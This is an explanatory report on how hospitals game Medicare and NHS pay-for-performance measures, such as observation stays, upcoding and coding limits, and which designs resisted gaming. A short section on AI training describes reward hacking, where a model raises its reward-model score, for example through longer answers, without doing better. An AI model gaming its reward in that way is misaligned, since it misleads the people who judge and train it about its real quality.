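# Which reward designs resisted gaming in hospital pay-for-performance, and why

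## How hospitals are paid for performance, and what gaming means

Pay-for-performance is payment that rises or falls with a provider's measured results. Medicare, the US federal health insurance program that mainly covers people aged 65 and over, has paid hospitals nationwide partly on this basis since 2012. England's National Health Service (NHS) has run its own schemes since the early 2000s. These schemes are meant to improve care, but they base payment on a number that stands for it, such as the share of patients who come back within a month. Hospitals can often improve the number without improving the care. Gaming means improving the measured result in ways that do not serve the measure's purpose, whether or not they break a rule.

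Designers of a hospital pay-for-performance scheme have to choose what to measure, how to adjust for sicker patients, who records the data, how scores determine payment, and how to check and correct the results. This report examines which of those choices have reduced gaming and how strong the evidence is. Much of the evidence is observational, and several reforms changed many features at once, so when gaming fell after a reform, it is rarely clear which change caused the drop.

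Suppose a 78-year-old woman goes home after hospital treatment for heart failure and returns nine days later, short of breath. The hospital treats her overnight and sends her home the next afternoon. Medicare may not count this as a readmission. According to its guide for patients, *Inpatient or outpatient hospital status affects your costs*, a person becomes an inpatient only when a doctor orders it and the hospital formally admits her. Until then she is an outpatient, even if she spends the night. If the hospital keeps her under observation without admitting her, it bills the observation stay as outpatient care. Medicare's readmission count includes only inpatient stays, so her return does not raise the hospital's readmission rate.

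Observation may also be the right classification. The same guide describes admission as generally appropriate for patients likely to need two or more midnights of hospital care, and she needed one. The hospital also gives up an inpatient payment by not admitting her. But a hospital that faces a penalty for readmissions has a reason to prefer observation that is unrelated to her heart. That choice may cost her money, because her status affects what she pays and can affect whether Medicare covers a nursing facility afterwards. No one can tell from her chart alone which reason prevailed. Researchers still dispute how much of the national fall in readmissions is due to observation stays.

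### Payment by the case

The performance schemes build on an ordinary price list. Medicare pays most hospitals a fixed amount per inpatient stay, set in advance according to the stay's diagnosis-related group (DRG). *Hospital Acute Inpatient Services Payment System* (2025), a guide from MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, explains the calculation. Medicare adjusts a national base rate for local wages, then multiplies it by the DRG's weight, which reflects how costly patients in that group usually are compared with all patients. If treatment costs the hospital less than the payment, the hospital keeps the difference.

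The principal diagnosis and any procedures place the stay in one of 346 base groups. Most of these groups split into two or three severity levels, depending on whether the record shows a comorbidity (a condition the patient arrived with) or a complication (one that developed during the stay), and whether it is major. This produced 772 groups in 2026. A hospital can list up to 24 secondary diagnoses for each stay.

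An example shows how much one of those diagnoses can add to a payment. HFMA's *Fiscal Year 2027 Medicare Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System* (2026), a summary of the payment rule by an association of hospital finance staff, lists labor and non-labor amounts that add up to an operating base rate of $6,848.98 for the fiscal year that began in October 2026. Suppose a base group has three severity levels with weights of 0.7, 1.0 and 1.5 (invented round numbers). In an area with average wages, Medicare would pay about $4,794, $6,849 and $10,273 for them. A single major complication in the record would move a patient from the lowest level to the highest and raise the payment by $5,479, before Medicare adds anything for capital costs, teaching or low-income patients.

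### Medicare's three performance programs

The Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program (the readmissions program) began cutting payments in October 2012. As CMS's *Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program* explains, it covers heart attack, heart failure, pneumonia, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, coronary bypass surgery, and planned hip or knee replacement. For each of these the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, calculates a ratio:

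excess readmission ratio = predicted readmissions ÷ expected readmissions

The top figure is a statistical estimate of unplanned readmissions within 30 days, based on the hospital's own performance with its own patients. The bottom figure is an estimate of how many an average hospital would have had with equally sick patients, judging by their recorded diagnoses. Accounting for how sick patients are in this way is called risk adjustment. A hospital with 110 predicted readmissions and 100 expected has a ratio of 1.10. CMS then compares each hospital with the median of a peer group that serves a similar share of patients who also qualify for Medicaid, the program for people on low incomes. The resulting penalty can cut base payments by up to 3 percent for all of the hospital's traditional Medicare stays, including those for conditions outside the six.

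Penalties are common and mostly small. CMS estimated that 2,358 of 2,832 eligible hospitals would lose money in 2027, according to HFMA, and that the penalties would average 0.48 percent of those hospitals' payments. Pifer Parduhn (2026) reported in *Medicare penalizes more hospitals for readmissions* that the actual count was 2,334 hospitals, or 80 percent, up from 78 percent a year earlier. The share is this high largely because exceeding the median on one condition is enough for a penalty, and about half of all hospitals will exceed it on any given condition. The 2027 penalties are the first to count members of Medicare Advantage, the private plans that now cover more than half of Medicare's beneficiaries. Sepsis will be added to the list of conditions in 2030, after two years in which hospitals receive their results confidentially without being penalized.

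The Hospital-Acquired Condition Reduction Program ranks hospitals by their average score on six equally weighted measures: five infection rates from a national surveillance network, and one composite measure (a score built from several others) of safety events such as falls, which CMS calculates from billing claims. The worst-scoring quarter of hospitals lose 1 percent of their Medicare inpatient payments, and the rest lose nothing. For 2027, CMS expects to penalize 721 of 2,891 hospitals. *Teaching and Safety-Net Hospital Penalization in the Hospital-Acquired Condition Reduction Program* (Serpa, Gemeinhardt and colleagues, 2024) points out that the best performers receive no reward. Because the penalized share is fixed, a hospital that leaves the worst quarter is replaced by another. Of 761 hospitals with a penalty in 2020 and a known result for 2021, 268 avoided a penalty in 2021, while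 267 others were newly penalized.

Value-based purchasing moves money between hospitals without saving Medicare any. CMS withholds 2 percent of each hospital's base payments, about $1.9 billion in total in 2027, and redistributes all of it according to each hospital's total score. The score is based on death rates for five conditions and procedures, complications after hip and knee replacement, infections, sepsis treatment, a patient survey, and Medicare's spending per patient. On each measure, a hospital earns points for its level of performance or its improvement, whichever gives more. HFMA reports an estimate that 51.7 percent of the 2,448 participating hospitals will receive more than was withheld. The five infection rates in the ranking program also count here, so an unreported infection can help a hospital in both programs.

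For a hospital with $100 million a year in base payments, the largest possible readmissions penalty is $3 million, and a typical one is about $480,000. The hospital-acquired condition penalty is roughly $1 million, and value-based purchasing puts $2 million at stake. DRG coding affects the whole $100 million, so it creates a larger temptation to game than the quality programs do.

Medicare also pays hospitals for reporting quality data, even if the results are bad. CMS's *FY 2027 Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System* (2026) describes a separate program that gives hospitals a smaller annual payment increase if they fail to submit the data. According to HFMA, the reduction is a quarter of the projected rise in the prices hospitals pay for what they buy. CMS projects a 3.2 percent rise for 2027, so the reduction is 0.8 percentage points, and these hospitals get an increase of 1.5 percent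 instead of 2.3 percent.

### The English schemes

Payment by Results, which the NHS phased in from 2003–04, paid hospitals for activity, despite its name. It set a national price for each healthcare resource group, the English counterpart of the DRG, so a hospital earned more by treating more patients or by recording them in higher-priced groups. Later English payment rules combine such prices with fixed budgets.

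Best practice tariffs, which began in 2010, tie part of the price to how the hospital delivers care. For a hip fracture, the hospital earns a supplement only if the patient's treatment meets every criterion on a list, including surgery within 36 hours and assessment by a specialist in the care of older people. By 2012–13 the supplement had reached £1,335 per patient.

From 2004, the best-known waiting-time target required emergency departments to admit, transfer or discharge 98 percent of patients within four hours of arrival. The government lowered the figure to 95 percent in 2010. For much of the target's history, published ratings and the risk to managers' jobs put more pressure on hospitals to meet it than the price of each case did.

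The three Medicare programs and the best practice tariffs are performance schemes. The waiting-time targets belong with them, even where the reward was a good rating or a manager keeping their job. DRG payment and Payment by Results are ordinary payment rules that pay for a type of case regardless of the patient's outcome. They still create the same temptation to game, because the amount paid depends on a record the hospital writes. Payment rules and performance schemes also share that record, since the diagnoses that coders enter for payment are also used to risk-adjust the readmission ratio.

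### Four kinds of gaming

The most direct kind of gaming is changing the record. Upcoding means recording a patient as sicker, or a treatment as more complex, than the facts support. ACHI's *Medicare Hospital Payment Models* (2026), a comparison of Medicare's payment methods, lists vulnerability to upcoding as a drawback. Upcoding can raise the DRG payment and improve the hospital's score at the same time. If the hospital with 110 predicted readmissions records its patients as sicker, and this raises its expected number from 100 to 108, its ratio falls from 1.10 to about 1.02 even though just as many patients come back. A hospital can also change the record by leaving something out, such as an infection it should have reported.

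A hospital can also keep its records accurate but move patients into a category that the measure ignores, such as observation stays. It could use a measure's exclusions in a similar way. The new sepsis measure leaves out planned readmissions, patients discharged to hospice and patients who leave against medical advice. These exclusions have sound clinical reasons, but each one also gives hospitals a way to keep patients out of the count. Medicare has dealt with this kind of gaming before. A fixed price per stay rewards a hospital for sending patients elsewhere early, so Medicare pays by the day, up to the full price, when a patient is transferred to another hospital at least a day sooner than is usual for the DRG. MedPAC explains that, for certain DRGs, the same rule covers discharges to nursing facilities and other follow-on care.

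Hospitals can work to a cutoff wherever a small difference in the score makes a large difference in the consequence. Under a four-hour waiting target, staff have a reason to hurry a patient who has waited three hours and fifty minutes, regardless of how ill the patient is, while a patient who has already waited five hours no longer affects the result. The worst-quarter rule creates a similar cutoff. A hospital just inside the worst quarter can avoid losing 1 percent of its payments by improving its score slightly, while a hospital in the middle of the ranking gains nothing by improving.

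Avoiding costly patients is the hardest kind of gaming to detect, because patients a hospital turns away do not appear in its records. Fixed prices create the motive. Medicare reduces it with outlier payments, which cover 80 percent of a hospital's costs beyond a threshold, but in 2027 the hospital must first absorb a loss of $49,346 on the case. Performance penalties can add to the motive if risk adjustment fails to capture how sick some patients are. Serpa and colleagues found that major teaching hospitals with many low-income patients had about twice the odds of a hospital-acquired condition penalty as non-teaching hospitals with fewer such patients. This cross-sectional comparison cannot separate worse care from sicker patients. If sicker patients explain the difference, a hospital could improve its score by treating fewer of them.

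### Fraud and better records

Gaming and fraud overlap, but they are not the same. A hospital commits both when it bills for a condition it knows the patient does not have. A hospital that keeps returning patients under observation instead of admitting them, with a doctor's honest agreement each time, may break no rule but still defeat the purpose of counting readmissions.

Heavier coding can also correct the record. If a patient was malnourished and the old record left it out, adding the diagnosis makes the payment and the risk adjustment more accurate, even when the hospital's motive is money. When CMS updates the rate for capital costs each year, it removes growth in recorded severity that comes from better coding alone. HFMA reports that CMS projected 0.5 percent growth in recorded severity for 2027 and judged that all of it reflected a real increase in severity. That judgment applies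 to the national total, and determining whether a code in a single hospital's claims is justified requires reading the patient's chart.

### A test for resistance

A design resisted gaming if the score still tracked the outcome it stood for once payment depended on that score. Suppose readmissions fall from 20 to 17 per hundred discharges. If all overnight returns, including observation stays, also fall, from 24 to 21, the improvement appears to be real. If they stay at 24, the only change is that three patients in every hundred are now recorded as observation stays instead of readmissions.

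The test requires an outcome that the hospital is not paid on and cannot easily redefine, which is why studies in this literature so often use deaths. It also requires an incentive large enough to matter. If the payments are trivial, even a poorly designed scheme will pass, because hospitals have little reason to game it. A scheme can also pass without improving care, and patients may still benefit somewhat from one that is partly gamed.

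### The parallel in AI training

Developers of AI systems face a related problem. In preference training, they train a model on people's comparisons or ratings of its outputs. Often they use these judgments to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which outputs people prefer, and then adjust the first model to get higher scores from it. The score is a proxy for human judgment and, like a readmission rate, it can be gamed. If the raters tended to favor longer answers, training can produce longer answers that are no more correct. This is called reward hacking, which means that the model scores high without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Hospitals have staff, patients and lawyers, unlike models, which limits how far any lesson carries over. But the designer's choices are much the same in both fields, and researchers can train a model twice with one feature changed,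 an experiment that has seldom been possible in hospital payment.

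## What the measure counts, and the case of observation stays

Medicare's readmission rate doesn't count a return to the hospital if the patient is kept under observation, as in the example of the woman with heart failure, or if the first stay was under observation. Patients may not notice the difference. Sheehy, Locke and colleagues (2023) explain in *Health care policy that relies on poor measurement is ineffective* that observation patients are often on ordinary wards and their stays look just like inpatient ones. For the conditions in the readmissions program, nearly one in five returns within 30 days goes uncounted because of these exclusions.

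The rule affects both the numerator and the denominator of the rate. A hospital with 1,000 heart failure discharges and 220 returns has a rate of 22 percent. If its doctors keep 20 of the returning patients under observation, the numerator falls to 200 and the rate to 20 percent. If they instead keep 50 patients under observation the first time, those patients drop out of the denominator and any later returns they make drop out of the numerator. That helps the hospital only if the 50 were more likely than average to come back. If just 5 of them would have returned, the rate rises to 215 out of 950, or 22.6 percent. So a hospital that wants a better score has more to gain from relabeling returns. Relabeling first stays mostly makes the rate harder to compare over time, because it changes the mix of patients counted.

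### What happens when observation stays count

Sabbatini, Joynt-Maddox and colleagues (2022), in *Accounting for the Growth of Observation Stays*, recalculated the national trend with observation stays included. They drew 8.9 million hospital stays from a 20 percent sample of Medicare claims. They compared the 15 months before Congress created the program in March 2010 with the period from October 2012, when penalties began, to the end of 2015. To separate the program's effect from general trends, they subtracted the change for conditions outside the program from the change for the three conditions Medicare penalized first (heart attack, heart failure and pneumonia). This method, difference-in-differences, assumes that the two groups would have followed parallel trends without the program.

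| How returns count | Penalized conditions | Other conditions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inpatient stays only, as Medicare does | −1.48 | −1.13 | −0.35 |
| Observation also counts as a return | −0.72 | −0.42 | −0.31 |
| Observation counts as a return and as a first stay | −0.66 | −0.76 | +0.10 |

*Change in the 30-day return rate, in percentage points. Differences may not match exactly because of rounding.*

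By Medicare's count, the rate for the penalized conditions fell from 22.14 to 20.65 percent. With observation stays included throughout, it fell less than half as much, from 23.32 to 22.66 percent. The program's apparent effect, about 40,000 fewer hospitalizations a year by Medicare's count, disappears, with a final estimate of +0.10 (95 percent confidence interval −0.14 to 0.33).

The smaller fall and the missing program effect have different causes. The fall shrinks almost entirely because observation stays are counted as returns, but this shrinks the fall in the other conditions by about as much, so most of the difference between the groups remains. The difference disappears only when observation stays also count as first stays, because the rate for the other conditions then falls faster. In those conditions, observation grew from 14.1 to 21.3 percent of all stays, and observation patients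 came back less often than inpatients (about 14 percent against 19 percent). A growing share of low-risk patients lowers the average return rate even if no patient's risk changes. Weighting the two return rates by these shares suggests that the changing mix produced about half of the 0.76-point fall.

The full count could correct the comparison or distort it, depending on who the extra observation patients were. Sabbatini and colleagues believe that most of them would previously have been inpatients. If so, Medicare's count had been losing its healthier patients, and the full count restores them. But if some would previously have gone home from the emergency department, the full count exaggerates the improvement in the comparison group and could hide a real effect of the program. The evidence that the full count halves the fall is therefore stronger than the evidence that the program had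 no effect.

Sabbatini and colleagues also compared hospitals in the program with exempt ones, which include small rural hospitals, federal hospitals and those in Maryland. For the penalized conditions, readmissions fell about half a point more at the exempt hospitals, whether or not observation stays were counted. The exempt hospitals differ from the rest in many ways, so this is weak evidence that the program did nothing, but it is hard to reconcile with a large benefit.

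Emergency visits are a bigger omission than observation stays. In *Emergency Department and Observation Revisits and the Hospital Readmission Reduction Program*, Pyakuryal, Pudasainee and colleagues (2025) counted 11,633 returns within 30 days at one Milwaukee hospital network between 2015 and 2023. Inpatient readmissions made up 72.7 percent, emergency visits 19.8 percent and observation stays 7.5 percent. According to Sheehy and colleagues, Wadhera's research group found in 2019 that total returns for the penalized conditions had risen nationally when emergency visits and observation stays were included with readmissions. By the test in the previous section, the score had stopped tracking the outcome it was meant to represent.

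The same distortion appears among patients the program does not cover. *Trends in Preventable Hospitalization Rates for Children*, a study of six US states, reports large declines in preventable hospitalizations in inpatient data, but adding observation stays shrank those declines and in some cases reversed them. In Wisconsin, observation rose from 13.2 percent of children's stays in 2012 to 42.6 percent in 2019, an increase that Medicare's readmission penalties cannot explain.

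### Whether hospitals did it to avoid penalties

If penalties had pushed hospitals toward observation stays, these should have grown faster for the penalized conditions than for others. Wright, Parrish and colleagues (2023) tested this on 7.2 million stays in *Medicare's hospital readmissions reduction program and the rise in observation stays*. All six researchers had also worked on the 2022 study. From the period before the program to the first two years of penalties, observation rose from 2.15 to 3.95 percent of stays for the three penalized conditions. It rose from 4.16 to 5.83 percent for comparison conditions that hospitals also treat mainly as inpatient cases. These increases were almost equal, at 1.80 and 1.67 percentage points. A hospital's own penalty status made no significant difference, and neither did the later addition of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease to the program.

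The result is a little less clear than it looks. The use of observation grew by 84 percent from its starting level for the penalized conditions and by 40 percent for the others. After penalties began, it also rose faster for the penalized conditions, by 0.02 percentage points a month. Wright and colleagues call this difference too small to matter clinically, but over two years it would add up to about half a point, on a base of about 3 percent. The study's comparison between conditions would also miss a hospital that responded to the penalties by using more observation for all patients. Wright and colleagues think that unlikely, because readmissions fell noticeably less for the other conditions, as one would expect if hospitals had concentrated on the penalized ones.

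Their main argument against deliberate gaming is financial. Billing a stay as observation can cost a hospital more than 75 percent of the inpatient payment, while the average readmissions penalty in 2018 was $217,000. At the 2027 base rate of $6,849 for a stay of average weight, a 75 percent loss is about $5,100 per stay, so relabeling about 42 stays would cost a hospital as much as the average penalty.

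That arithmetic is a weaker argument against relabeling a few returns than against doing it wholesale. A hospital slightly above its peer group's median might escape a penalty by relabeling a handful of returns, at a cost of perhaps $25,000 to $50,000. The measure is partly protected because nobody can tell in advance which returns would make the difference. Medicare has usually based each year's penalty on three past years of stays, and it compares the hospital with a median that depends on its peers' results, so a doctor deciding whether to admit a returning patient or keep them under observation cannot tell whether the choice will affect the penalty.

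Wright and colleagues attribute the growth in observation mainly to payment auditors, who were rejecting short inpatient stays regardless of diagnosis, and to medical advances that shortened treatment. If an auditor is likely to reject the inpatient bill, the hospital loses much less revenue by choosing observation, and it also avoids a possible readmission. Avoiding a rejected bill and avoiding a readmission both favor observation, so the two motives are hard to separate in billing data.

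*Readmissions, Observation, and the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program* (Zuckerman 2016), an earlier study, reached a similar conclusion by comparing hospitals. Zuckerman and colleagues in the federal health department, which oversees Medicare, analyzed claims from 3,387 hospitals. Between 2007 and 2015, readmissions for the penalized conditions fell from 21.5 to 17.8 percent of discharges, while the share of patients who returned for observation rose from 2.6 to 4.7 percent. Part of the fall in readmissions came from a change in how many diagnoses hospitals could record. Observation was already rising before the law, and its rate of increase did not change when the law passed. Hospitals that increased observation more between 2010 and 2012 did not cut readmissions more (correlation −0.03).

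That correlation suggests there was no large-scale substitution, but substitution on a much smaller scale would not show up in it. The average hospital had about 25 stays a month for these conditions, so a single hospital's change in either rate includes a lot of chance variation, which pushes the correlation toward zero. Zuckerman also counted observation stays only as returns to hospital, never as first stays.

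In *The Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program*, a 2016 letter to the journal that had published Zuckerman's study, Woolhandler, Himmelstein and colleagues disputed the study's explanation for the growing use of observation stays. Zuckerman's team had suggested that hospitals were unsure which inpatient stays auditors would reject. Woolhandler's group doubted that such confusion could have kept growing for years and led hospitals to sacrifice billions of dollars. This is a fair objection to confusion as a cause, but it doesn't make the penalties a more likely one. They came to $521 million nationwide in 2022, and a hospital that expects an auditor to take back its payment has reason to prefer observation even if it isn't confused.

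The 30-day limit allows a sharper test, because patients who return on day 30 should be much like those who return on day 31, but only the first group can count against the hospital. If hospitals were using observation to avoid penalties, they should use it more on day 30 than on day 31. *The Effect of the Hospital Readmission Reduction Program* (Albritton, Belnap and Savitz, 2017) compared the length of observation stays on either side of the limit, using 19,815 stays after heart failure at 419 hospitals. It found no difference overall or at penalized hospitals. At nonpenalized hospitals, stays were about an hour longer just inside the limit, but this difference was not significant under a different statistical model or a narrower range of days. The same team's *The Effect Of The Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program* (2018) found no overall effect on whether returning patients were placed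 under observation, but at nonpenalized hospitals observation use was 5.4 percent higher just before the limit than just after it.

The effect may appear only at hospitals without penalties because moving returning patients into observation lowers a hospital's readmission rate, which makes a penalty less likely. But chance often produces an effect in one subgroup when the whole sample shows none. The method also detects only hospitals that behave differently on day 30 and day 31, so it would miss a hospital that had become more willing to use observation on every day of the month.

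Counting observation stays shrinks the fall in readmissions by more than half, so they distorted the measure whatever hospitals intended. The evidence that hospitals in general moved patients to observation to avoid penalties is weak. Wright, Zuckerman and, according to Sheehy and colleagues, MedPAC looked for this in national data and did not find it. Some hospitals may still have done it, since the cutoff studies don't rule it out for heart failure patients and national averages could hide individual cases. Sheehy and colleagues go further and attribute the problem to the *appropriate* use of observation under Medicare's own rules. A designer has reason to change the measure in either case, because it would have become a less accurate record of what happened to patients even if every hospital had classified every stay honestly.

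### Counting days instead of readmissions

Medicare already has a measure that closes the main gap. Excess days in acute care adds up the time a patient spends in an emergency department, under observation or in an unplanned readmission during the 30 days after discharge. The National Quality Forum reviews health care measures, and its *Measure Worksheet* quotes the measure's developers at Yale, who argued that reporting each kind of return separately encourages hospitals to recategorize readmissions as observation stays.

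The measure's common unit is the day. CMS counts an emergency visit as half a day, rounds observation time up to the next half day, and counts a readmission by its length.

| What happens after an inpatient discharge | Readmission measure | Days in acute care |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency visit, then home | 0 | 0.5 |
| 20 hours under observation | 0 | 1 |
| One-night readmission | 1 | 1 |
| Six-night readmission | 1 | 6 |

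The woman with heart failure in the previous section adds one day to this measure for her night under observation. Admitting her for the same night would also have added one day, so the hospital gains nothing on this measure by classifying the stay as observation.

CMS then adjusts for how sick the patients were and expresses the result per 100 discharges:

excess days = 100 × (predicted days − expected days) ÷ discharges

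"Predicted" and "expected" mean the same here as in the readmission ratio. A hospital with 400 discharges, 560 predicted days and 520 expected days has 40 excess days, which gives a score of 10 per 100 discharges. A negative score is better than average. According to the worksheet, a tenth of hospitals scored below −25.4 for heart failure in 2016–2019, and a tenth scored above 36.3.

Switching from readmissions to excess days in acute care would change which hospitals are penalized. ACP Hospitalist Weekly's *Excess days in acute care may improve performance measurement for hospitals* (2020) reports a study in which Wadhera and colleagues scored 3,173 hospitals from the 2019 program on both measures. Penalty status would change for 27.0 percent of hospitals on heart failure, 28.3 percent on heart attack and 24.9 percent on pneumonia. Fewer small and rural hospitals would face penalties. Of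 the 564 hospitals in the best group for heart failure readmissions, 280 dropped to a lower group when scored on excess days.

Some of these shifts come from weighing long readmissions more heavily than short ones, which has nothing to do with observation, and some are probably chance, so they do not show that a quarter of hospitals had been hiding returns. Wadhera and colleagues used each hospital's estimated score without its margin of error, and those margins are wide. When the measure's developers randomly split each hospital's heart failure patients into two halves and scored each half, the agreement between the two scores was only 0.527 (1 is perfect) among hospitals with at least 25 admissions. The National Quality Forum worksheet also shows that the risk model is only slightly better than chance at separating patients who will need further acute care from those who will not (a c-statistic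 of 0.59, where 0.5 is chance). *Recalculating Readmissions* (2020), an editorial on the study, accepted that the new measure gives a more accurate estimate of hospital use. In a passage quoted by ACP Hospitalist Weekly, it calls both measures "poorly designed to measure quality of care and patient safety."

### Where Medicare uses excess days

In 2026 CMS uses the measure mainly in the program that pays hospitals for reporting, where hospitals lose no money for a bad score. Patients can look it up under the name "hospital return days," as NEJM Journal Watch notes. It has three versions, for heart attack, heart failure and pneumonia. In its rule of July 2026, CMS added Medicare Advantage patients to all three, shortened the scoring period from three years to two, and adopted a fourth version, for diabetes, that takes effect for 2029 payments. CMS also included the heart attack version in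 BPCI Advanced, a trial of paying a single price for a whole episode of care.

The readmissions program still counts only inpatient readmissions, and the sepsis measure due to join it in 2030 is also a readmission rate. Sheehy and colleagues point out that if the program counted observation stays, Medicare would be treating them as inpatient stays when it calculates penalties and as outpatient care when it pays the bill, and hospitals would object. Patients would also have reason to object, because Medicare covers a nursing facility only after three nights as an inpatient, and the observation nights it counted against the hospital still wouldn't qualify. Abolishing observation as a separate status would solve both problems, but Sheehy and colleagues think it unlikely.

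The way excess days are calculated removes the reward for relabeling a return. The reporting program gives hospitals little reason to look for other ways to improve the score, so nobody yet knows whether they would find them if the incentive were stronger.

### What gaming it leaves open

The first stay must still be an inpatient one, so a patient kept under observation from the start never enters the measure, however many days of care follow. This gap is small so far for the conditions in the program, since observation made up only 4.4 percent of their stays in the last period Sabbatini and colleagues studied. It would be much larger in a measure that covered all conditions.

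Because the measure counts days, a hospital can lower its score by sending returning patients home sooner, whether or not they are ready. It can also keep patients longer the first time, since the measure doesn't count days before discharge. The developers concede this in the National Quality Forum's *All-Cause Admissions and Readmissions Spring 2021 Cycle* (2021), replying to the Heart Failure Society of America, which had warned that patients already leave too early. For a patient who is still unstable, a longer first stay is good care. Medicare's fixed price per stay limits the tactic, because the hospital usually bears the cost of the extra days.

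The 30-day limit remains, and so does the incentive that Albritton and colleagues looked for. One response is to match the window to how long the risk lasts. CMS is developing a version of the measure for outpatient procedures, and its contractor compared patients' daily use of acute care after a procedure with their use in a randomly chosen earlier period. CMS's *Outpatient Excess Days in Acute Care (EDAC) Technical Expert Panel* (2026) reports that the added risk faded after about 17 days for hospital outpatient departments and 11 days for surgery centers, but lasted only 2 or 3 days after endoscopies. Fourteen of the 15 panel members who voted favored different windows for different procedures. A shorter window would hold hospitals responsible for fewer events they cannot control, but it would still have a cutoff and so would leave the incentive in place.

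The measure's risk adjustment also has two weaknesses. Recording more diagnoses can raise the expected number of days and so improve the score, as it can with the readmission ratio. And the heart failure version does not adjust for poverty. The median score was 6.6 excess days at hospitals with the largest share of patients who also qualify for Medicaid, compared with −0.7 at hospitals with the smallest share. If that gap reflects patients' circumstances more than the quality of care, a hospital could improve its score by avoiding poor patients.

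### The dispute over deaths

Relabeling a return does not necessarily change the patient's treatment. Turning away someone who needs a hospital bed is far more serious, and researchers have argued for years over whether the readmissions program led to deaths this way. Sabbatini and colleagues cite several studies that raise the possibility, at least for heart failure. The Heart Failure Society told the National Quality Forum that researchers had linked hospitals' success on the readmission measure to excess deaths over the same 30 days.

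Khera, Dharmarajan and colleagues (2018), in *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality*, found no such effect. Several of them worked at the Yale center that develops readmission measures for CMS. They examined 9.2 million Medicare stays for heart attack, heart failure and pneumonia from 2006 to 2014 and tested whether the trend in deaths changed when Congress created the program or when penalties began. For heart failure, the unadjusted rate of death within 30 days of discharge rose from 7.4 to 9.2 percent. But the rate adjusted for patients' health had been rising since 2007, three years before the program existed, and its slope did not change significantly at either date.

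The finding makes a large, sudden harm unlikely, but a smaller one could have gone undetected. After the program was announced, the monthly rise in heart failure deaths after discharge went from 0.004 to 0.010 percentage points. The confidence interval for that change runs from a slight improvement to a worsening of 0.015 points a month. A worsening of that size would have added up to almost half a percentage point by the time penalties began. Deaths *in* hospital had been falling for heart attack and heart failure, but that decline stalled significantly after the announcement before resuming under the penalties. Khera and colleagues do not treat the stall as evidence of harm, and a trend study cannot show what caused it.

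A measure of excess days in acute care would still miss patients who die at home shortly after discharge, because they add no further days. Medicare scores death rates separately in value-based purchasing, but it counts deaths for 30 days from admission and returns for 30 days from discharge. If a patient spends ten days in the hospital and dies at home 25 days after discharge, the death comes 35 days after admission and is not counted, although a readmission on the same day would have been.

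## Adjusting for sicker patients without rewarding heavier coding

Medicare has to adjust any measure for how sick each hospital's patients were, or the hospitals that take the sickest patients would get the worst scores. The adjustment is vulnerable to gaming because it relies on diagnoses the hospitals record themselves.

Researchers usually make the adjustment by comparing what happened with what the records predict:

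risk-adjusted rate = (observed rate ÷ expected rate) × average rate for all patients

A statistical model estimates each patient's probability of readmission from age, sex and recorded diagnoses, and the expected rate is the average of those probabilities. Medicare's excess readmission ratio uses a "predicted" rate as its numerator instead of the observed rate, which pulls small hospitals' results toward the average. Heavier coding still raises the expected rate.

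Suppose a hospital discharges 1,000 heart failure patients and 200 are readmitted. The model predicts a 25 percent chance of readmission for patients with recorded kidney disease and 15 percent for everyone else (invented figures). Of the 1,000 patients, 500 have kidney disease, but at first the coders record it for only 300 of those 500.

| Patients recorded with kidney disease | Expected readmissions | Observed readmissions | Ratio |
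|---|---|---|---|
| 300 (too few) | 180 | 200 | 1.11 |
| 500 (correct) | 200 | 200 | 1.00 |
| 600 (too many) | 210 | 200 | 0.95 |

The same 200 patients are readmitted in every row. Moving from the first row to the second corrects the record, and moving from the second to the third is upcoding, but both look like better care. In the online appendix to *Impacts of Performance Pay for Hospitals*, Gupta (2021) calculates what such a change was worth under the program's original formula. The yearly penalty for a condition was roughly the amount by which the ratio exceeded 1, multiplied by the hospital's average yearly revenue from that condition. If this hospital earned $2.3 million a year from heart failure, a ratio of 1.11 would cost it about $256,000 a year, and a ratio of 1.00 would cost it nothing.

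The program compares hospitals with one another over the same years, so a hospital gains from heavier coding only if its coding grows faster than other hospitals'. But if all hospitals record more, a researcher who applies one risk-adjustment model to many years of data will see readmissions improving across the whole country.

### The longer claim form of 2011

In a 2018 study of 6.3 million admissions, Ibrahim and colleagues attributed 63 percent of the national fall in readmissions to heavier coding, according to *Hospital readmission reduction*, the University of Michigan's summary of the study. Between 2008 and 2014, the number of secondary diagnoses recorded rose by 39 percent at hospitals in the readmissions program and by 20 percent at hospitals outside it.

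That gap looks like gaming, but the team could not tell exaggerated coding from a real increase in sickness. Andrew Ryan, one of the researchers, pointed out that hospitals might have recorded too little before the program rather than too much after it.

Ody, Msall and colleagues (2019), in *Decreases In Readmissions Credited To Medicare's Program To Reduce Hospital Readmissions Have Been Overstated*, attributed much of the growth to a change in the electronic form for Medicare claims. Until the end of 2010, the form had room for nine diagnoses, plus a tenth for the external cause of an injury. A new version, which most hospitals adopted in January 2011, had room for 25. In November 2010, 81 percent of admissions listed nine or ten diagnoses. Two months later, only 15 percent did, and 70 percent listed 11 or more. The share with eight or fewer hardly changed, as expected if the old form had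 been cutting off longer lists.

The new form came into use between the program's creation in March 2010 and the first penalties in October 2012, when readmissions also appeared to fall fastest. To see how much the form contributed to that apparent fall, Ody and colleagues calculated patients' risk twice for 7 million stays, once from every diagnosis on the previous year's claims and once from only the first nine diagnoses on each claim.

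| Period | All diagnoses | First nine only |
|---|---|---|
| Before the program (January 2007 to March 2010) | −0.18 | −0.17 |
| From the law to the first penalties (April 2010 to September 2012) | −1.22 | −0.71 |
| After penalties began (October 2012 to November 2014) | −0.44 | −0.56 |

*Yearly change in the risk-adjusted readmission rate for heart attack, heart failure and pneumonia, in percentage points.*

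With all diagnoses, the yearly fall sped up by 1.04 points after the law passed. With only the first nine, the speed-up was 0.54 points, or 48 percent smaller. This smaller speed-up adds up to 1.35 points over the 30 months before penalties began, which would be a worthwhile improvement if the program caused it. Ibrahim's 63 percent is larger than Ody's 48 percent partly because it covers every increase in recorded severity, including any that was real, while Ody's covers only the diagnoses beyond the ninth.

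The form can also explain some of the gap between hospitals inside and outside the program. Ody and colleagues found that patients with the penalized conditions at program hospitals already had more diagnoses, so the extra room on the form added more to their records. The usual comparison group is critical access hospitals, which are small and mostly rural. Medicare pays them based on their costs, so they also have less reason to look for another diagnosis.

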